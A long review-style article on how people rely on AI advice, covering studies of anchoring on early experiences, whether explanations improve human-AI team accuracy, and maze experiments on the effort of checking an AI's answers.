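RoboLeader made two wrong suggestions in every mission, so all its operators saw its mistakes at about the same rate. In ordinary use, people's first experiences with a system can differ by chance. If a system is right 80% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, about a third of its users will see no mistakes in their first five cases, and about a quarter will see two or more. If these early cases shape what people believe about the system, some users will go on to trust its answers more than others do.

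People can also anchor on the AI's answer within a single case, as the car buyer did on the price of 9,000 euros. This calls for a different remedy from anchoring on early experience, which affects what someone thinks of the system in general. An answer affects one decision, and may sway it even if the person has distrusted the system for months.

### Checking kitchen rules with a video search tool

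In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations protect people from anchoring on early experience. Participants checked whether the staff of an imaginary restaurant followed nine rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". They had 30 cooking videos and an AI tool that recognised activities in them. After choosing an action, an object and a location from menus, they saw which videos the tool did and did not count as matches. They could watch any video before deciding whether the staff had followed the rule.

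Four rules involved items the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved items it recognised badly, such as pineapples. *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the experiment, reports that the tool's accuracy was above 92% for each item it recognised well. For the others, the tool often listed videos that did not match or missed the video that showed someone breaking the rule. The ninth rule checked that participants were paying attention.

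About half of the participants started with the tool's strengths and the rest with its weaknesses. In both cases, about half also received explanations when they opened a video. The explanations marked the segments behind the tool's answer, listed the three most likely combinations of action, object and location, and showed the tool's confidence in each component. The others saw only the video and whether it counted as a match. Of 116 students, 110 passed the attention check, which left 26 to 29 in each of the four groups.

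| Measure | Effect of starting with weaknesses | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about the rules | Fewer | No clear effect |
| Estimated accuracy on strong items | Lower, and too low | No clear effect |
| Estimated accuracy on weak items | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Predicting the tool's output | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Confidence in those predictions | Lower, without explanations | Higher |
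| Searches per rule | No clear effect | Fewer |

The students who saw the tool's strengths first judged those strengths more accurately but made more mistakes. Knowing that the tool is good at finding carrots doesn't help anyone check its answers about pineapples. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in mistakes, a modest effect.

Neither group judged the tool's weaknesses better than the other, perhaps because many of them were hard to notice. Students could find a false match by watching the few videos the tool had listed, but they had to search the much longer list of non-matches to find a video it had missed.

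Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to overreliance, but they inferred this from the mistakes and from students' reports of how they used the tool. They did not measure how often students accepted a wrong result. Fatigue could also have contributed. The task took about 20 minutes, and students who started with the tool's strengths reached the hard rules last, when they may have been less willing to watch more videos. Giving all students the same later rules, whether their start was good or bad, would have ruled this out.

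### Explanations raised confidence without improving predictions

Early success with a tool could lead a student to make mistakes later. A student who searches for carrots several times and gets correct results may conclude that the tool recognises food. When the student then searches for pineapples, the matches look credible, and the explanation seems to confirm them by marking a segment of the video and showing high confidence in "pineapple". A student who has already seen the tool mistake other things for pineapples may read the same display as another mistake. The explanation shows what the tool detected, so both students still have to look at the video to check whether a pineapple was there.

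Students who saw the system's strengths first reported using the explanations more, which fits this account. But the statistical test treated 162 ratings from 54 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Nourani and colleagues found no evidence that explanations strengthened or weakened the anchor. The difference in mistakes between the two orders should have been larger among students who received explanations if explanations strengthened the anchor, and smaller if they weakened it. However, with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

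Explanations did affect confidence. Students predicted whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. They were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing, but those with explanations were more confident. Without explanations, students who saw the tool's weaknesses first were less confident than those who saw its strengths first. This difference was no longer significant with explanations, because they made the students who saw weaknesses first more confident without improving their predictions.

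Students with explanations also needed fewer searches per rule than students without them, and made about as many mistakes. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that explanations made the students more efficient.

### Why a bad start may last longer

Whether a first impression lasts may depend on whether users can recognise later mistakes. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods to novices and to people with at least a year of university coursework in entomology. A simulated classifier named the animal correctly in 19 pictures and wrongly in 21. Some participants saw all the correct answers first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone received explanations that highlighted the parts of the animal an entomologist would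 use to identify it, so the experiment can't show what difference explanations made.

The order of right and wrong answers had no significant effect on the trust of the 56 novices, who overestimated the classifier's accuracy either way. Among the experienced participants, those who saw the wrong answers first trusted the classifier less on average than any other group. Only 8 of these 27 said their trust had risen by the end, although the classifier had stopped making mistakes. One noticed the improvement but found the earlier misidentifications "too scandalous" to forgive.

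A good start did not have as lasting an effect on the experienced participants. Of the 28 who saw correct answers first, 21 said that their trust in the classifier fell once the mistakes began. Failures may affect trust more than successes do, whether or not they come first. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, the image-recognition experiment in which people rated their trust 40 times, also found that a failure changed trust more than a success did.

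*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) found a similar asymmetry when reliability changed over 300 trials. Participants identified the dominant colour in a display with the help of an automated recommendation. For one group, the recommendations went from 100% to 50% reliable, and trust started high and then declined. For another, they improved from 50% to 100%, but a member of the team writes in Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* that these users never regained any trust and that it continued to drop.

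This distrust is sometimes reasonable. The insect classifier was wrong in more than half of cases, so an expert who judged it on its whole record had good reason to distrust it. An expert would have had to notice that it had changed before choosing to rely on its later answers. People may also judge a system too soon. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that participants in a virtual-reality experiment judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence.

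### Larger experiments found smaller effects

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) tested order effects with 713 people on a different task. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box marked where a fictitious classifier had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 pictures each. The boxes were right 60% of the time overall. Their accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for some participants, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed constant for the rest.

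Participants in all three groups placed the boxes about equally well and rated the classifier almost identically. Order had its clearest effect when the classifier placed a box wrongly on a difficult picture. In those cases, the boxes of people who had seen many mistakes early overlapped with the classifier's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. As in the kitchen study, early failures made people less likely to follow wrong answers, but the effect was small.

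In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the developers had updated the classifier in between. The classifier's performance was good, average or bad in the first session and the same for everyone in the second. Keeping the second session the same avoids the problem of the kitchen study, where only some of the students got the hard rules last. The first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the classifier in the second, or on how they rated it afterwards. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update, but everyone was told about an update, so the experiment can't show whether the announcement explains the result.

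The task may explain why early experience mattered less here. Participants had to look at every box, and a misplaced one was often obvious. Students in the kitchen study could accept a list of matches without opening the videos, so their opinion of the tool had more influence on what they checked. Early experience probably matters most where checking is optional or difficult, but nobody has compared the two tasks directly.

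### Anchoring on the answer to one case

In a classic experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel of numbers to stop at 10 or 65, spun it, and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, recalls that people who saw 10 estimated 25% and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the question. An AI's answer is usually informative, so people should give it some weight, which makes it harder to tell when they give it too much.

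Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express this as a formula. Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass a course. In simplified notation, the odds they give to a pass are:

odds of a pass = E^α × A^β × P^γ

E is how strongly the student's record points to a pass, A is how strongly the AI's answer does, and P is the odds of a pass before seeing either. All three exponents equal 1 for someone who weighs everything correctly, while β is above 1 for someone who anchors on the AI's answer.

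Suppose the record makes failing three times as likely as passing, so E is 1/3, and P is 1. The AI predicts a pass, and the user believes it is right 70% of the time, so A is 70/30, or about 2.3. With β = 1, the odds of a pass are about 0.8, and the user rightly overrules the AI. With β = 2, the odds rise to about 1.8, and the user follows the AI. A user who believes the AI is right 85% of the time has an A of about 5.7. The odds are then about 1.9 even with β = 1, so this user follows the AI without anchoring on its answer.

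The formula helps separate the two kinds of anchoring. Early experience changes how accurate people think the AI is, and so changes A, while anchoring on one answer raises β. An experimenter who sees only that someone agreed with the AI can't tell which kind of anchoring caused the agreement.

Rastogi and colleagues told 47 people that their AI was 85% accurate and gave them 15 practice cases chosen to match that figure. In the 36 test cases, the AI was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions. People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25. More time therefore seemed to help, although the confidence interval for the effect came close to zero. Disagreement in the other cases stayed near 10%, so low that Collins suspects an error in the chart.

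In a second experiment with 479 people, the AI lacked three useful facts about each student that the participants could see. Its accuracy was about 60%, though participants again heard 85%. The most telling cases are those in which it was wrong and had low confidence:

| Group | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, 25 seconds for these cases | 37.5% |
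| AI, 25 seconds and a "low confidence" label | 43.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds for every case | 36.4% |

The AI's wrong answers did a lot of harm in this experiment, and extra time alone barely reduced it. People did better when they also saw a label explaining why they had more time, but no group saw the label without the changes in time, so we can't tell how much the label would have helped by itself. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one without an AI.

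Collins objects that following a system's advice isn't a bias when people have been told, and shown in practice, that the system is 85% accurate. The example above supports this objection. The experiment shows that wrong advice misled people, but much of the reason may be the accuracy figure they were given. Collins also suspects that if the AI really had been right 85% of the time, the main problem would have been people rejecting its advice too often, like the students who turned down a better contrast detector.

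The form of the explanation may also affect anchoring within a single case. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which people thought aloud while using an AI. Graphs showing which inputs mattered led to anchoring, while examples of similar cases did not, apparently because the examples encouraged people to assess the prediction for themselves. Designers can also ask users for a first guess before showing them the AI's answer.

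### What a first session should contain

Nourani and colleagues suggest that a user's first session include both correct and incorrect answers, along with the system's accuracy and known weaknesses. In the kitchen study, they recommend showing mainly the system's strengths at first, with occasional errors and explanations of why they happened. They did not test either kind of session, and the results of the larger experiments suggest that the benefits could be small where users check every answer anyway.

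A session for the kitchen tool could put carrots and pineapples side by side and reveal what each video showed. Users would then learn which searches to check, which is more useful than a general impression that the tool is good or bad. The session should include a video the tool missed, since users are unlikely to discover that kind of mistake by themselves. Novices especially need someone to point out the mistakes, because the insect study suggests that they may otherwise trust a poor system whatever order they see its results in.

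If designers chose the cases at random, many users would finish a short session without seeing a mistake, since a system that is right 95% of the time makes an average of one mistake in 20 cases. Designers can add more mistakes, but they should then tell users that the session contains more than usual and give the real accuracy. Otherwise users may underestimate the system, just as Rastogi's participants overestimated theirs after practice. If an update changes what the system does well, users need new examples, because people who gave up on the old version may never notice the improvement.

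## Explanations and team accuracy on reviews and law-school questions

Even users who know a system's weaknesses may not improve on its answers. A team achieves complementary performance when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this "synergy" in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, and they use "augmentation" for a team that does better than the person alone.

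An experiment they describe shows the difference. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. The same experimenters had people identify birds with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. This is complementary performance, because the team did better than either the people or the AI alone.

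This is a harder test than asking whether the AI helped, because people can only improve on the AI by overruling it. They gain when they correct a wrong answer and lose when they reject a right one:

team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = (1 − p) × share of wrong advice corrected − p × share of right advice rejected

If the AI is right 87% of the time and people reject one in ten of its right answers, they have to correct two thirds of its wrong answers to match the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 60% of the time and people reject right answers at the same rate, they have to correct only 15% of its wrong answers.

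A team that falls short of complementary performance can still be useful, for example where the law requires a person to decide, or where people catch rare mistakes with very serious consequences. But merely doing better than unaided people doesn't show that anyone on the team caught the AI's errors.

### Why a much stronger AI hid the problem

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked back at experiments in which explanations had seemed to improve people's decisions. In each of them, the AI would have done better without the people. Four of the results were:

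| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, another study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting someone's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

People who judged the hotel reviews without the AI did little better than guessing. The AI was right about many of the reviews they got wrong, so following it more often would raise their scores. A persuasive explanation could have this effect without helping anyone spot the AI's mistakes.

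People who do well alone already agree with the AI in most of the cases it gets right, so a persuasive explanation adds little there and can do more harm when the AI is wrong. An experiment can show whether explanations help people catch errors only if its participants do well alone and the AI is not much better than they are.

### An AI about as good as its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Their experiments had 1,626 participants from a crowdsourcing site, about 100 in each group. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and others did the same for 50 Amazon book reviews. The rest answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a US exam that tests reasoning about short arguments. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, unaided people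 scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT.

In each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. Some groups also saw the words that supported the opposite answer in a second colour, either every time or only when the AI was less confident than usual. Another group saw phrases a researcher had picked by hand. Highlighting can't easily show why an argument fails, so people answering LSAT questions read short written explanations based on a preparation book.

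Participants found out after each question whether they had been right. Those who judged reviews earned a bonus if they scored above 90%. The AI scored 84%, so they could not earn the bonus by always following it.

Every group that had the AI's help did better than both the AI alone and people alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer. With about 100 people in each group, the highlights are unlikely to have improved accuracy by more than a percentage point. No explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks, and phrases picked by hand did no better than those picked by LIME.

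These averages combine a gain and a loss, because explaining the AI's answers on beer reviews and LSAT questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 84% of the beer reviews, so the drop in accuracy when it was wrong had to be about five times the gain when it was right for the two to cancel out. This is plausible for people who could already judge most reviews on their own.

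Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. On these reviews, most people could recognise the AI's mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these mistakes to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT.

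The confidence figure may have been hard to improve on because it was already low for most of the AI's mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence figures. But someone who overruled all 25 would also have rejected 18 correct answers.

To do better, people needed a way to tell the 7 from the 18. Showing them both sides when the AI was unsure made them agree with it less often but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Few people seem to have used explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Among those in the sample who had explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them for checking. Another 9% used the highlights to read faster.

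The experiments compared explanations with a strong alternative, the AI's confidence, which Bansal and colleagues had adjusted on the reviews to match how often the AI was right. Explanations might add more where no such figure is available. Participants in every group also saw the AI's answer before forming their own view, so they may have anchored on it.

### Rationales that covered every answer

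Bansal and colleagues found no automatic way to produce reasonable explanations for LSAT questions, but language models can now write them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports much better results with rationales from ChatGPT-5. Eighty university students, mainly from science and engineering, each answered ten hard LSAT questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

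All the students saw the AI's answer. One group of 20 saw nothing else, and a second group also read ChatGPT-5's rationale. A third group read the expert explanations from Bansal's experiment, and a fourth saw the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave each option.

| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
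| Answer and ChatGPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The rationales reduced both underreliance and the harm from wrong advice, whereas Bansal's explanations usually reduced one but increased the other. The rationales raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, 16 from questions the AI got right and 8 from questions it got wrong. Only the students who read them scored higher than the AI's 60%, but even they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

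The rationales may have helped because they covered all four options. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on how each option related to the question or argument. Students could compare these sentences with the question and might notice that another option fitted the argument better than the AI's choice. A rationale that only defended the AI's choice would have made this comparison harder.

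The expert explanations may have been less useful because of how Bansal and colleagues wrote them. The preparation book explained only the correct answers, so the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong option, which makes that option look better without revealing what is wrong with it. But no group read a ChatGPT-5 rationale for the chosen answer alone, so we can't tell how much covering all four options helped.

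ChatGPT-5's probabilities were also less reliable than the confidence figures for Bansal's reviews. The model often gave wrong answers very high probabilities, and the researchers did not adjust these figures to match its accuracy. The two experiments therefore don't show that rationales are better than a reliable confidence figure.

The sample was small, especially for studying how people catch errors. Students who saw rationales corrected the AI's wrong answers in 38 of 80 decisions, compared with 22 of 80 for students who saw only the answer. These decisions involved just four AI mistakes, so one or two that were unusually easy to spot in the rationales could account for much of the difference.

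The improvement in overall accuracy was statistically significant. The evidence on correcting mistakes is less clear, because the paper gives the same test result for corrections as for accuracy, which may be a copying error. The experiment also had no group without the AI, so we can't tell whether the students with rationales did better than they would have alone.

The researchers selected the questions so that ChatGPT-5 would be right on only 60% of them. If students who saw rationales accepted and corrected answers at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy, they would do better than the AI only when it was right less than about 81% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 85%, which is worse than the AI alone but much better than the 59% or so that students who saw only its answers would score. However, people might accept more answers from a more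 accurate AI, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

### Visual puzzles gave a different ranking

Rationales had no distinctive effect on accuracy in the paper's other comparison, in which 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing a pattern's missing panel from eight options. The AI was again right 60% of the time. Students scored 24.6% without it and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, depending on what else they saw.

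People who saw the probability of each option had the highest score and corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers. Those who read a language model's rationale corrected only 16.2%. These differences could be due to chance, although the difference in corrections was close to significant (p = 0.055). The groups also differed in other ways. The rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, while the probabilities came from a program trained on this kind of puzzle. The researchers selected the puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so some groups may have had AI mistakes that were easier to spot.

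A written rationale may be harder to check against a picture than against a text. If it describes how shapes change from row to row, the reader has to find those shapes and see whether the description is right. An LSAT rationale refers to statements the reader can look up in the question. The researchers suggest this as one possible reason for the different results, but the two tasks also differed in the models used and the quality of the probabilities.

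Students who saw the AI's probabilities could have made better use of them. The researchers applied a simple rule to these students' answers, using the AI's answer when its first choice was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, and the student's answer otherwise. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers set the threshold before looking at the students' results, but did not test the rule with a new group.

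### Trust and responsibility when judging car prices

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations might lead people to give up a right answer. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. None of the participants found out whether their answers were right.

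The AI had been right 98% of the time in testing, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right on only half the cars. On average, each participant changed about one right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. The researchers then estimated how this perceived transparency was related to harmful changes, in which people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one:

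| Path from perceived transparency | Estimated effect on harmful changes |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI more responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and saw it as equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and see it as more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful changes. Someone who sees the AI as partly responsible for the outcome may feel less need to check its answer.

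The total effect on helpful changes was almost the same, at +0.174. As with Bansal's beer reviews, people seem to have become more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

The evidence for this account is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers varied only whether people saw explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task, so some people may have reported more trust because they had followed the AI. The direct benefit also appears only after adjusting for trust and responsibility. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful changes.

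The published correlations imply that people given explanations made about 0.3 more harmful changes over the twelve cars than people without them. With 200 participants, this difference is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that its explanations backfired, though explanations could plausibly do so by increasing trust or shifting responsibility.

### What many experiments show on average

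Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. To compare tasks with different scoring, they express differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. On Bansal's beer reviews, one standard deviation was about five percentage points among people who saw the AI's answer and confidence.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27. Both covered only tasks in which people chose between categories. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

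| Effect of AI advice with explanations | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Compared with AI advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit comes from the advice itself. An extra 0.09 standard deviations would have raised accuracy on the beer reviews by about half a percentage point. Even that may be an overestimate, because Haag found an effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

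Haag also found no significant difference between highlighted inputs, similar examples and counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the input would have led to a different answer. The type of explanation may matter less than whether it suits the task, as the results on the LSAT questions and visual puzzles also suggest.

The two meta-analyses classify confidence figures differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as explanations, which left Bansal's experiments with no advice-only group, so they excluded those experiments from the comparison of explanations with advice alone. Haag counted an answer with a confidence figure as advice alone. The two small effects therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

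Explanations may have a bigger effect in some experiments than the small average suggests. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in another study could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. We also can't tell from the average whether people ignored the explanations or whether gains on right advice cancelled out losses on wrong advice. The result also depends on how accurate the experimenters made their AIs.

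Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, to see whether human-AI teams did better than either partner alone. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was better. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, as in the bird experiment.

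Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers emphasize explanations less. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers in Vaccaro's analysis included groups that found out the right answers during the task.

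Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that teams with explanations but no such feedback did 0.31 worse than the better partner alone. Teams with both did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty interval for this estimate includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference for teams without explanations. People who learn that the AI was wrong can look back at its explanation for signs of the mistake, and may recognise them next time. Without feedback, they can judge an explanation only by whether it seems right.

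None of the experiments tested this by giving feedback to some people and not to others, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Bansal's paper is one of the ten with feedback. Its teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, even when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and adding explanations did not significantly improve their results.

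## Maze experiments on the effort of checking an AI

Checking an explanation can take as much work as doing the task alone. To check an argument for an LSAT answer, for example, people have to read the argument as well as the question and the options. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people often accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 online workers solved mazes with a simulated AI.

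Each maze had four exits, only one of which was correct. The AI suggested an exit, and the participant then chose one. The task required no special knowledge, and the researchers could make it harder by enlarging the maze. When the AI was wrong, a participant guessing at random would choose the exit it suggested 25% of the time, so a higher rate would suggest that people were following the AI.

The AI was right on 80% of the mazes, and people in pilot studies were right on 83.5%. When the AI was right, its explanation showed a valid path to the exit. When it was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the mistake. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. The researchers didn't tell them how accurate the AI was.

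### Highlighted paths helped on hard mazes

In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Half of each group solved 30 easy and medium mazes, and the AI's answer was wrong for six of them. The rest solved 15 hard mazes, and the AI's answer was wrong for three.

The table gives estimated overreliance for a typical participant on a typical maze, calculated from the model coefficients in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the experiment. Averages across all participants would be somewhat less extreme.

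| Maze | AI's answer only | Answer and highlighted path |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 20% | 9% |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 67% | 27% |

The difference was statistically clear only on hard mazes. On easy mazes, almost nobody accepted a wrong answer, so the highlighted path had almost no errors to prevent. The researchers argue that it made no difference there because it saved no effort, but the result would have looked the same even if that explanation were wrong.

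The second experiment added 170 people who read the path as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path but were harder to follow. On hard mazes, their overreliance was about 65%, almost the same as without an explanation.

In the third experiment, the AI's mistakes on hard mazes were easier to see. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped when it hit a wall, and overreliance was roughly 7%. For another 15, the path turned blue after the wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. These 15 people saw only about 45 wrong answers in total, so the true rate could still be several percent. The researchers also recruited these two groups, and the one with written directions, after the first experiment instead of randomly assigning all participants to groups.

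The blue path shows that people reject an answer they can see is wrong, but it is not a very realistic explanation. A system that could detect that its path went through a wall could look for another path instead of showing that one to the user.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high with the smaller bonus. Someone who accepted half of the wrong answers when the bonus was 1 cent would accept about 28% when it was 50 cents. This is the best evidence that people weigh effort against reward, because the larger bonus didn't make the mazes or the explanations easier.

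The fifth experiment measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits by solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits by solving it with an explanation as well. The offer for solving it with an explanation rose when they refused it and fell when they accepted it. After five choices, one group had given up about 27 credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones. The other group, which worked only on medium mazes, gave up about 25 credits for a highlighted path and 7 for written directions. People evidently value explanations that save them work, but the experiment doesn't show that they use the explanations to check the AI. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

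### When checking is worth the effort

In the cost-benefit account, overreliance results from a choice, which may be unconscious. A user can accept the AI's answer, solve the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. The other two avoid most mistakes but take work. Users tend to choose the option that seems to offer the most for the effort.

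Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents to the user, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The user would give up 20 cents to avoid solving a hard maze alone, 18 cents to avoid following written directions, and 3 cents to avoid following a highlighted path. A user who finds a mistake then has to solve the maze. Because the AI is wrong 20% of the time, this adds an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 cents to the effort cost of checking.

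| What the user does | Expected reward | Expected effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Solves the maze alone | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Checks the written directions | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| Checks the highlighted path | 50 | 7 | 43 |

A user who sees only the AI's answer, or the answer with written directions, does best to accept it unchecked. When the path is highlighted, checking becomes the best choice, so overreliance falls. When a maze is easy and takes only 2 cents' worth of effort to solve, working alone has a net value of 48 cents, so the user has little reason to accept the AI's answer unchecked even without an explanation.

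An explanation that makes checking cheaper than solving the task may still not be enough. If following the highlighted path cost 8 cents, checking would have a net value of 38 cents, and the user would still accept the answer. In general, checking beats accepting when:

cost of checking + (1 − p) × cost of solving < (1 − p) × value of a correct answer

Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. If a correct answer were worth $1.50, even solving the hard maze alone would be worth more than accepting the AI's answer (130 cents versus 120). Higher AI accuracy makes checking less worthwhile. If the AI were right 95% of the time, accepting its answer would be worth 47.5 cents and checking the highlighted path only 46. The experiments kept the AI's accuracy at about 80%, so they did not test whether people check a more accurate AI less.

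Users may also value a correct answer less than the people it affects do. An employee who gets the same pay either way may reasonably skip checking the AI's answer, even though a mistake would hurt a customer. An explanation that makes checking easier can help, but so can giving the employee a stronger reason to be right.

The account has less support outside mazes. The researchers first tried questions about Wikipedia passages of either one or five paragraphs, but found no large effect and stopped early. Many participants wrote that they had skimmed the passage or searched it for key words, so the longer text may have added little work. If so, the result would fit the account, but it also shows how hard it can be to predict which tasks people will find laborious.

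*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested other tasks, with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network in one experiment and 210 people correcting short texts in another. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in both. An incomplete explanation should usually take more work to check than a complete one, so its benefit may come from prompting people to think for themselves.

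The account implies that designers should look for explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing such explanations and that "maybe we need to build some."

### Explanations that let users verify the answer

For some tasks, no highlighting of the AI's reasons would make its answer easy to check. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let users verify the answer, and that showing how the AI reached it is not enough.

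Suppose someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says he was born there. The user can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. To find this out, the user has to read the rest of the review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

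The highlighted praise may be a faithful explanation of why the AI got the review wrong, but it doesn't reveal the mistake. An explanation can also help without being faithful. If one program picked a maze's exit and another drew a path to it, the path wouldn't show how the first program chose the exit, but the user could check whether the path crossed any walls. Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, though faithfulness may help people understand a system over time.

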